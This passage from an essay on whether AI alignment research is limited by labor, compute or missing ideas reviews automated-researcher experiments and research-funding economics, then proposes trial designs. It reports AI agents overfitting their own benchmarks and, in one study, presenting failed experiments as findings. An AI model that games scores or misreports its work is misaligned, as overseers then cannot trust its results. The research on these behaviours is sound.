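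Two longer runs show how uneven progress can be. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The table shows the best combined score at each point.

| Time | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
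| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

Stopping the larger run after a day would have missed almost half of its eventual score, but running it for the full week brought 112 more submissions and no improvement in the last 80 hours.

A smaller trial had more encouraging results for commercial models than the April trial. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The agent closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This comparison overstates the agent's performance, because the agent was working to improve the score on that audit and only ten failures counted.

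### Whether variety and human direction help

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether it helps to send researchers in different directions. In April it helped a great deal. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each began from a human proposal with 30 that had none, and found no difference. They also tested jailbreaks with seven teams that had no human proposal, seven whose agents all shared one, and seven whose five agents each had a different one. The three kinds of team performed about equally, with the teams that had no proposal slightly ahead. They conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

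Part of the explanation is that the August proposals did not keep the agents on different approaches. The instructions let an agent abandon its proposal once something else clearly worked better. Teams with five different proposals started with 1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one, but this difference disappeared after about twenty methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3. In April, the suggestions did keep the team spread out. The August result shows that initial variety fades quickly, but not what effect lasting variety would have.

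The problems also differed. For many of the August failures, the literature already had a good recipe, and the agents found it. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. Variety helps little when researchers already know roughly which approach works. In weak-to-strong supervision, they didn't know, and most of the published methods scored only about 0.2. This difference also bears on the dispute about missing ideas, since an agenda that lacks an idea looks more like the April problem than the August ones.

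The August evidence is better on the narrower question of whether to give agents a human's first idea, because it has 30 runs on each side, while the April comparison had one team per side. According to the August paper, both groups read the same survey of human research before they started, so the experiment did not test whether agents could do without human ideas altogether.

Other comparisons in the August study rest on single runs, and the study reports that repeated runs of the same condition vary by more than the gaps between conditions. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap with the full setup and 17.1% without the shared forum. This is only weak evidence that agents build on one another's work, which some writers on online forums doubt that human alignment researchers do. In another run, agents without internet access but with a ready-made survey of the literature closed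 29.4%, about six points more than with the full setup. Chance is a more likely explanation for that difference than internet access harming research.

### When compute buys researcher time

The $18,000 spent on the April experiment paid for model use and the machines that ran the model's experiments, and none of it went to salaries. In August, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. For work that agents can do, a lab can add researcher time by buying compute.

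This blurs the line between a labor-limited agenda and a compute-limited one. Let H be human researcher time and split compute into K₁, which runs agents, and K₂, which runs experiments. If each unit of K₁ provides *e* hours of useful research, then

L = H + eK₁

When *e* is close to zero, as it was until recently, a labor-limited agenda gains almost nothing from more compute. Once *e* is large, the same agenda speeds up with more compute. Someone who recorded only total compute would measure a high elasticity for it and call the agenda compute-limited, although it had lacked researchers.

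The August design makes labor and compute especially hard to separate. Each agent had its own chip and each method got the same half hour of training, so adding an agent always added labor and compute in the same proportion. In the week-long runs, every agent had eight chips, or 96 per team. The authors suspect that the half-hour limit may have capped the results, which would make some of the ten problems compute-limited in the old sense of needing bigger experiments.

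People still did the work that the agents' scores depended on. In April, the researchers worked hard to build test data that was difficult to cheat on. In August, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark before accepting it. The $18,000 excludes this labor, which does not shrink when agents get cheaper. If each new problem needs a hand-built test, the number of people who can build good ones will limit how much agent labor an agenda can use. Wen and colleagues expect test-building to become the bottleneck.

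### The same labor without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a score to aim for. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agent can't have seen the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model that works on tables has changed.

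Each agent had six days, compute credits and $3,000 of model use. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines with almost no help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. In the persona project, the agent had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on an approach after five.

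Extra labor would probably not have made either agent's project succeed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then gave each an extra 24 hours, a small, direct measurement of the marginal return to more time. One agent used the time to run a last experiment, which failed. The other revised its draft, and its own AI reviewer still recommended rejection.

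These reviewers served as a kind of score. Over about fifteen rounds they never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. An agent can tell immediately from a PGR whether its latest idea beats the previous one, but when a review lists one fatal flaw among a dozen minor ones, the agent has to work out what matters.

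Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, they did not find the decisions close. A second attempt at one of the questions, with an OpenAI model, failed in much the same ways, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. The August experiment also used Claude Opus 4.8, which beat 28 researchers' proposals there on problems with a score but couldn't produce an acceptable paper here on a question without one. The difference must come from the kind of problem or from how the researchers set up the agents.

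### From gradable problems to whole agendas

Concluding from the Anthropic experiments that agents will speed up alignment research in general requires three premises: agents make quick progress on problems that a program can score, a better score means progress toward the agenda's goals, and most of an agenda's work consists of such problems or can be turned into them. The experiments strongly support the first premise, at least for small models and cheap experiments.

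The August study directly tests whether higher scores mean progress. Three teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a single benchmark to improve. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. The study then tried each team's winning method on other benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, and the average change was close to zero, so each team's labor had gone into learning its own benchmark. Scoring on several benchmarks at once produced methods that carried over, so researchers can fix this weakness if they have several good benchmarks.

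Interpretability researchers had no automated researchers to add when they were enlarging sparse autoencoders. Reconstruction error was outcome-gradable, so a team of agents would probably have lowered it very quickly. Google DeepMind and others later found that lower error had done little for the tasks they cared about. Agents would have reached that disappointing result sooner, which has some value, but a funder who judged progress by reconstruction error would have greatly overestimated the returns to labor.

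The weakest premise is that most of the work is gradable. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because public benchmarks for them already existed, and they name scalable oversight as an example of a hard-to-supervise task. Weak-to-strong supervision is a gradable stand-in for part of scalable oversight, and Wen and colleagues hope to bootstrap from it to work that is harder to grade. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked everywhere, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzy tasks, with people's imperfect judgments as the weak labels. Anthropic gives the example of training Claude to scope research projects well.

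The hope is reasonable, but it goes beyond what the experiments have shown, since one of the two methods tested did not work when moved from chat to code. Calculating PGR also requires a comparison with a student trained on correct labels. A fuzzy task has no correct labels, so nobody could calculate whether the method had worked. Developers would have to trust it because it had worked on other problems, and Bowkis and colleagues' warning about errors that many results share applies to that trust.

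How much this matters depends on the share of an agenda's work that is gradable, and that agents can therefore take over. If that share is g, and agents do it instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed, the agenda moves 1 ÷ (1 − g) times as fast. It moves twice as fast if half of the work is gradable and five times as fast if 80% is, however many agents join. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development at the leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-specified scores. An estimate of the gradable share for interpretability or scalable oversight would help a funder judge the value of automated researchers more than another record PGR would.

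## Study designs that could tell the diagnoses apart

A lab that adds AI agents to a problem can run the problem again without them, but a funder who pays for forty new interpretability researchers can't observe what the agenda would have produced without them. Economists call that unobserved output the counterfactual. The return to the forty researchers is what the agenda produced minus the counterfactual, so a study has to find other researchers whose output can approximate it.

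### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Money tends to go to research that already looks promising. Suppose two agendas each produce 20 good findings a year, and someone in one of them invents a technique that will raise its output to 30 even with no new money. A funder hears about the technique and gives that agenda a grant, and the next year it produces 33. In a before-and-after comparison, the grant appears to add 13 findings, although it added only 3. Comparing the two agendas gives the same wrong answer, because the other agenda lacks the technique and stays at 20.

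*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen in medicine. The success of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, may have led both governments and companies to spend more on research into cell signalling in cancer. Companies would then have filed more patents in that area even if the public money had achieved nothing.

The error can also hide a real return. Between 1998 and 2003 the United States doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of biomedical research. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the number of American biomedical papers kept rising at about its earlier pace, and considers this consistent with the idea that a slower increase would have achieved more. But the extra money may also have made up for a slowdown that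 was coming anyway as ideas got harder to find, and the national total of papers fits either explanation.

### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

The way the NIH awards grants provides a better comparison. Committees score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. The score of the last one funded is the "payline." Applications just above and just below the payline are about equally good, so the applicants who narrowly missed show roughly what those who narrowly won would have done without the grant.

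Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied every application for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. They found that winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, so a similar researcher without the grant would have published about fourteen papers. A funder who credited all fifteen papers to the grant would estimate a cost of about $113,000 per paper, but the one additional paper cost $1.7 million.

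Researchers who lose one grant often find another, which probably explains part of this small effect. Jacob and Lefgren therefore compared the value of an NIH grant with that of the next-best source of money, not with no money. This comparison is useful to a donor, since a donation changes little if someone else would have paid, but it is the wrong one for deciding what limits a field. If the winners ended up with only $700,000 more than the losers, for example, the additional paper cost $700,000. A study of bottlenecks has to record how much researcher time and compute each group received.

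Fellowships have cut-offs too, but a cut-off is less useful when passing it only slightly raises the chance of an offer. MATS's centralized review for summer 2026 sent about 600 applicants on to mentors, who made about 120 offers. People near the bottom of the 600 probably got very few. If one in ten of them got an offer, the gap in outcomes between applicants just above and just below the line would be a tenth of the fellowship's effect. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would show up as a gap of 0.03, which would take a hundred times as many people to detect as a gap of 0.3.

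The more useful cutoff is in each stream's ranked list, between the last applicant who got an offer and the first who didn't. If none of the 63 people on MATS's waiting list later got a place, comparing them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers could detect a gain of about half a standard deviation. For this comparison, MATS would have to follow the careers of people it rejected, whom its alumni survey doesn't reach.

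Even a perfect comparison of fellows with rejected applicants measures only the effect on those people, so it can't settle the dispute over the effect on the agenda. If the mentor would otherwise have spent the time on a junior colleague, the fellow may do better than the rejected applicant while the agenda gains nothing.

### Windfalls for a whole research area

Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring whole research areas, each defined as one disease studied with one set of methods in one year. For each area they looked only at applications close to the payline, where luck decides much of the outcome, and calculated how many the NIH would have funded if it had chosen among them at random. If an area had ten such applications and random choice would have funded five, but the NIH funded seven, the area got a windfall of two grants. Windfalls have nothing to do with how promising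 an area is, so a later difference in output between lucky and unlucky areas is probably an effect of the money.

"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" found that an additional $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led companies to file 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two to three grants. The count included patents in the area that didn't build directly on NIH research, so any displacement of private work by public money would have lowered the estimate. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. An interpretability grant might similarly help people working on oversight, and a study that counted only interpretability results would miss that.

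A funder of alignment research could copy this design if it scored proposals and funded them strictly in order. Some of the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call must have been luckier than others near the line, but 21 areas are far too few for this design. Azoulay and colleagues had data from 1980 to 2012 from an agency with 27 institutes and centers and about 180 review committees. A foundation that chooses its grants by discussion has no payline, and so no windfalls to measure.

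A lab can also lose compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of its ideas, such as a chip shipment arriving six months late or a cluster failing for a quarter. If labs recorded these interruptions and the projects they delayed, researchers could compare those projects with similar ones that did not lose compute.

### Paying researchers to change topic

A labor-limited agenda needs more people, but offering money may not attract them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists to a new subject. The NIH regularly sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. Myers compared how far each topic was from a scientist's earlier work with whether that scientist applied.

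Scientists mostly applied when they were already close to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about a hundred times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, and that the amount of money on offer mattered much less. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary of the work, estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million before changing research direction by 30%. Open Philanthropy's $40 million came to about $1.9 million per area.

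Machine-learning researchers are probably cheaper to move to a new topic than biologists, who may have spent years building a laboratory around one kind of experiment. Even so, Myers's result is a reason to measure the return to people separately from the return to money. An agenda could be badly short of researchers and gain a great deal from each new one, even if a large call for proposals mostly paid people already working on it.

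Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but who faced tighter budgets. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. The measured effect would therefore have been substantial at year two but very small at year six. But Myers also found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than repay the extra cost.

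### Grant lotteries

Awarding grants by lottery removes the need to find a natural experiment. In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some grants at random among applicants whom reviewers had shortlisted. Researchers, including a team at Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, compared the winners with the losers, following 88 people for an average of 3.8 years.

The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers, with a 95% credible interval from 0.67 to 1.39. Their papers received 1.06 times as many citations, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43. The data are therefore consistent with a grant cutting a researcher's output by a third or raising it by more than a third. The 7% increase that Jacob and Lefgren found is well inside the interval for papers. One of the researchers called the results inconclusive and described the study as a proof of concept.

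A randomized comparison can be fair but still imprecise. Judging from the width of that interval, detecting a 7% rise in papers with 80% power would have taken about 5,200 researchers, more than eight times McAleese's estimate of the number of people working on technical AI safety. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a page from a coalition of organisations working to reform research assessment, says the effect of such lotteries "remains largely unknown." HERC is now studying a larger scheme that uses a lottery, the British Academy's small grants.

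### Experiments for an alignment agenda

The simplest alignment trial would assign spare compute at random. A funder or lab first accepts projects in the usual way, so that all of them have staff and have passed review, and then draws lots to decide which ones get, say, five times their normal compute. The other projects still get everything they were promised. Within weeks, the funder can also see signs of which teams have too few people, because those teams will leave much of their allocation unused. Heavy use is weaker evidence that a team was short of compute, since most researchers will find something to run on free chips.

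Hiring is harder to randomize because few groups would agree to get nobody. A funder could instead promise every group two new researchers and draw lots for the start dates, spread over two years. Groups still waiting then serve as the comparison for groups whose hires have started. But the comparison ends when the last group's hires start. New researchers may also slow their colleagues down for the first few months, so a short gap between start dates could make hiring look harmful.

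Neither trial can show whether extra people help more when they also have extra compute. To test that, a funder would divide the projects in one agenda into four sets and give one set extra people, one extra compute, one both and one neither. Agents make this much easier on problems that a program can score. Wen and colleagues already compared nine agents with assigned directions against nine without. A lab could run similar comparisons that vary the number of agents and the chips per agent separately.

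| Experiment | If labor-limited | If compute-limited | If insight-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare compute, by lottery, for accepted projects | Ratings barely change and much of the compute sits idle | Ratings rise clearly | Teams use the compute and write more, but ratings barely change |
| Applicants just above and below a fellowship's cut-off | Those admitted go on to do clearly better work | They do better only if they also got more compute | They publish more, but the work rates no better |
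| New hires with randomly chosen start dates | Groups improve once the hires settle in | Little improvement and longer queues for machines | More papers with similar ratings |
| People, compute, both or neither | People help, and compute alone adds little | Compute helps, and people alone add little | No combination helps much |

Real agendas will rarely match one column exactly. In an agenda near balance, people and compute would both help somewhat, and the funder would learn that neither was a severe bottleneck. The additions should also be large, because only doubling the staff would give nearly the same result whether people and compute are complements or substitutes.

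If weak institutions are the problem, the results should look much the same as if an idea is missing, except that well-run groups should benefit from extra people and compute while badly run ones waste them. A funder could test this by adding a fifth set of projects that get only a research manager.

### How many projects a trial needs

Suppose blinded reviewers rate every project, and a funder wants to detect a gain of 0.3 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a typical project from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The number needed in each arm of the trial is

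n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here d is the gain, 0.3. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The formula gives 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.09, or about 175 projects per arm and 350 in all. That is about three fellowship cohorts of 120, if each fellow has a separate project. MATS runs two or three cohorts a year, so it could enroll enough people in 1 to 1.5 years.

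Doubling the $12,000 compute budget of each of 175 fellows would cost $2.1 million. Raising it fivefold would cost $8.4 million, which the hypothetical foundation could cover with its $10 million.

The calculation is optimistic in some ways. If fellows work in threes, 350 of them make only about 117 projects, and the trial could detect only gains of about half a standard deviation or more. A staggered hiring trial would be less sensitive because its unit is a whole group. Even if all 70 organisations McAleese listed took part, with 35 in each arm, the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect would be about 0.67 standard deviations.

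In the design with four sets, half of the 350 projects get extra compute and, separately, half get extra people. The trial estimates the average effect of each input as precisely as a trial of that input alone would. But if the two inputs strengthen each other, detecting an effect of the same size from that interaction takes four times as many projects. That is 1,400 projects, or nearly twelve cohorts and at least four years.

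Having more reviewers score each project would reduce the number of projects needed. If individual taste accounts for half of the variation in scores, as it roughly did at NeurIPS, and the 0.3 refers to one reviewer's scores, three reviewers per project would cut the number from 175 per arm to 117. Adding still more reviewers could not cut it below 88. Three reviews for each of 234 projects is 702 reviews, and the people best able to write them are the senior researchers many groups already lack.

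Blinding is also difficult in a compute trial. A reviewer who sees experiments on very large models can guess which projects won the lottery, and may be impressed by the scale. The funder could ask reviewers to rate a short statement of each project's question and answer that omits model sizes, though that would hide some of the evidence.

An alignment trial could still finish much sooner than most trials of research funding. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through an example trial for a British health research programme, designed to test whether funding good applications by lottery would benefit patients more than letting a panel choose. Detecting a gain of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power would require 132 funded studies per arm. With one application in five succeeding, that takes 1,320 applications and 7.3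 years. Because treatments then take years to reach patients, the final results would arrive around year 17 at the earliest.

A lottery for spare compute avoids most of that wait, because every project in it has already been selected, and reviewers can rate papers within a year or two. Stafford and colleagues guess that running such a trial might cost about £1 million, not counting the grants. They also recommend that several funders pool their applicants. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed that each major US federal science agency have a permanent unit to test new ways of funding research. Alignment funders could set up something similar on a much smaller scale.

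### What randomization can't reach

A trial of 350 projects measures how extra support affects the typical project, but someone who thinks an agenda lacks an idea cares about the rare project that supplies it. Suppose each project has a 1% chance of a decisive insight and extra support doubles it to 2%. With 175 projects per arm, a funder should expect about two insights without the extra support and three or four with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Detecting the doubling would take about 2,300 projects per arm, and a trial that failed to detect it would miss a very valuable effect.

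If the insight takes one person ten years of thought, the funder also has to keep two groups separate for a decade while people change jobs, win other grants and read each other's papers. Stafford and colleagues list exceptional advances among the possible outcomes of a funding trial, but consider breakthroughs an impractical target because they take so long to appear.

Signs that appear before a breakthrough might help. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes a study of a funding programme in which failed projects often led to new methods, new collaborations or better proposals. Systems that count papers and citations rarely record these outcomes. A funder looking for a missing idea could count the projects whose researchers changed the question for a good reason, but this count would be another proxy, because nobody has shown that such changes make a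 breakthrough more likely.

### Forecasts, later ratings and surveys

People in the dispute could make any of these trials more useful by writing down their forecasts beforehand. Suppose extra compute either raises ratings by 0.3 standard deviations or does nothing. Someone who thinks compute is the limit gives the gain a 70% chance, and someone who thinks labor is the limit gives it 10%. A trial with 80% power would then be about 5.5 times as likely to find a gain under the first forecast as under the second. An observer who trusted both forecasts equally should become about 85% confident in the first after a positive result, but only about 67% confident in the second after a negative one, because the trial could have missed a real gain.

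Registered forecasts also stop people from reinterpreting a result afterwards, which has been easy in this dispute. But people may register only predictions that are too vague or cautious for any result to contradict. Someone who thinks an idea is missing can reasonably refuse to forecast reviewers' ratings if the reviewers share the assumptions he thinks are holding the field back, but he would have to propose a different outcome to forecast before the trial starts.

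A funder could also have new reviewers rate the same papers five years later, since first ratings are a poor guide to which accepted papers turn out to matter. Later reviewers would know which methods failed, but their ratings could also be influenced by a paper's fame, which may come from a large lab's publicity as easily as from merit. Some projects will have changed so much that reviewers can't tell what the original funding bought. The results would also come long after the funder had to decide on the next round.

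Surveys are much faster. They can ask researchers what they would do with ten times the compute or ten times the staff. A researcher might describe a specific experiment, or might have no idea. Myers and Tham (2023) offer a good model in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They described a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen features to a nationally representative sample of academics and asked how it would change each person's research strategy.

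Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they were tenured professors. Longer grants and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. Myers and Tham infer from this that much of the racing in science is for resources. The tenure result should concern alignment funders because many people in the field are on short fellowships. A ten-year grant might free a senior researcher to look for a missing idea but leave a junior one worrying about the next job.

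An alignment version could show each respondent one of four offers (more compute, more staff, both or neither) and ask for a one-page plan for the next two years. Reviewers would then rate the plans without knowing which offer each respondent had seen. A sample of 350 researchers could finish this in a month, though that sample would be more than half of the whole field by McAleese's count.

This design has considerable weaknesses. Respondents may ask for whatever they would like a funder to buy. Few have ever had ten times their present staff, so most answers are guesses. The answers may also understate a shortage of ideas, because respondents can describe an experiment they lack chips for but not an idea nobody has had. And respondents give up nothing by writing a plan, whereas the scientists in Myers's NIH data had to decide whether to give up part of their existing work.

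An accurate estimate of the average return could still lead a funder to spend badly. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that researchers' actual inputs are often far from the best ones for them, and that the gap is hard to predict. By their estimate, dividing the existing money better would raise output as much as increasing science budgets by about 40% under the present allocation. If alignment is similar, one interpretability team may be short of compute while another is short of people. A trial that averaged results across both teams could show a modest return to each input and miss a much larger gain from giving each team the one it lacks.
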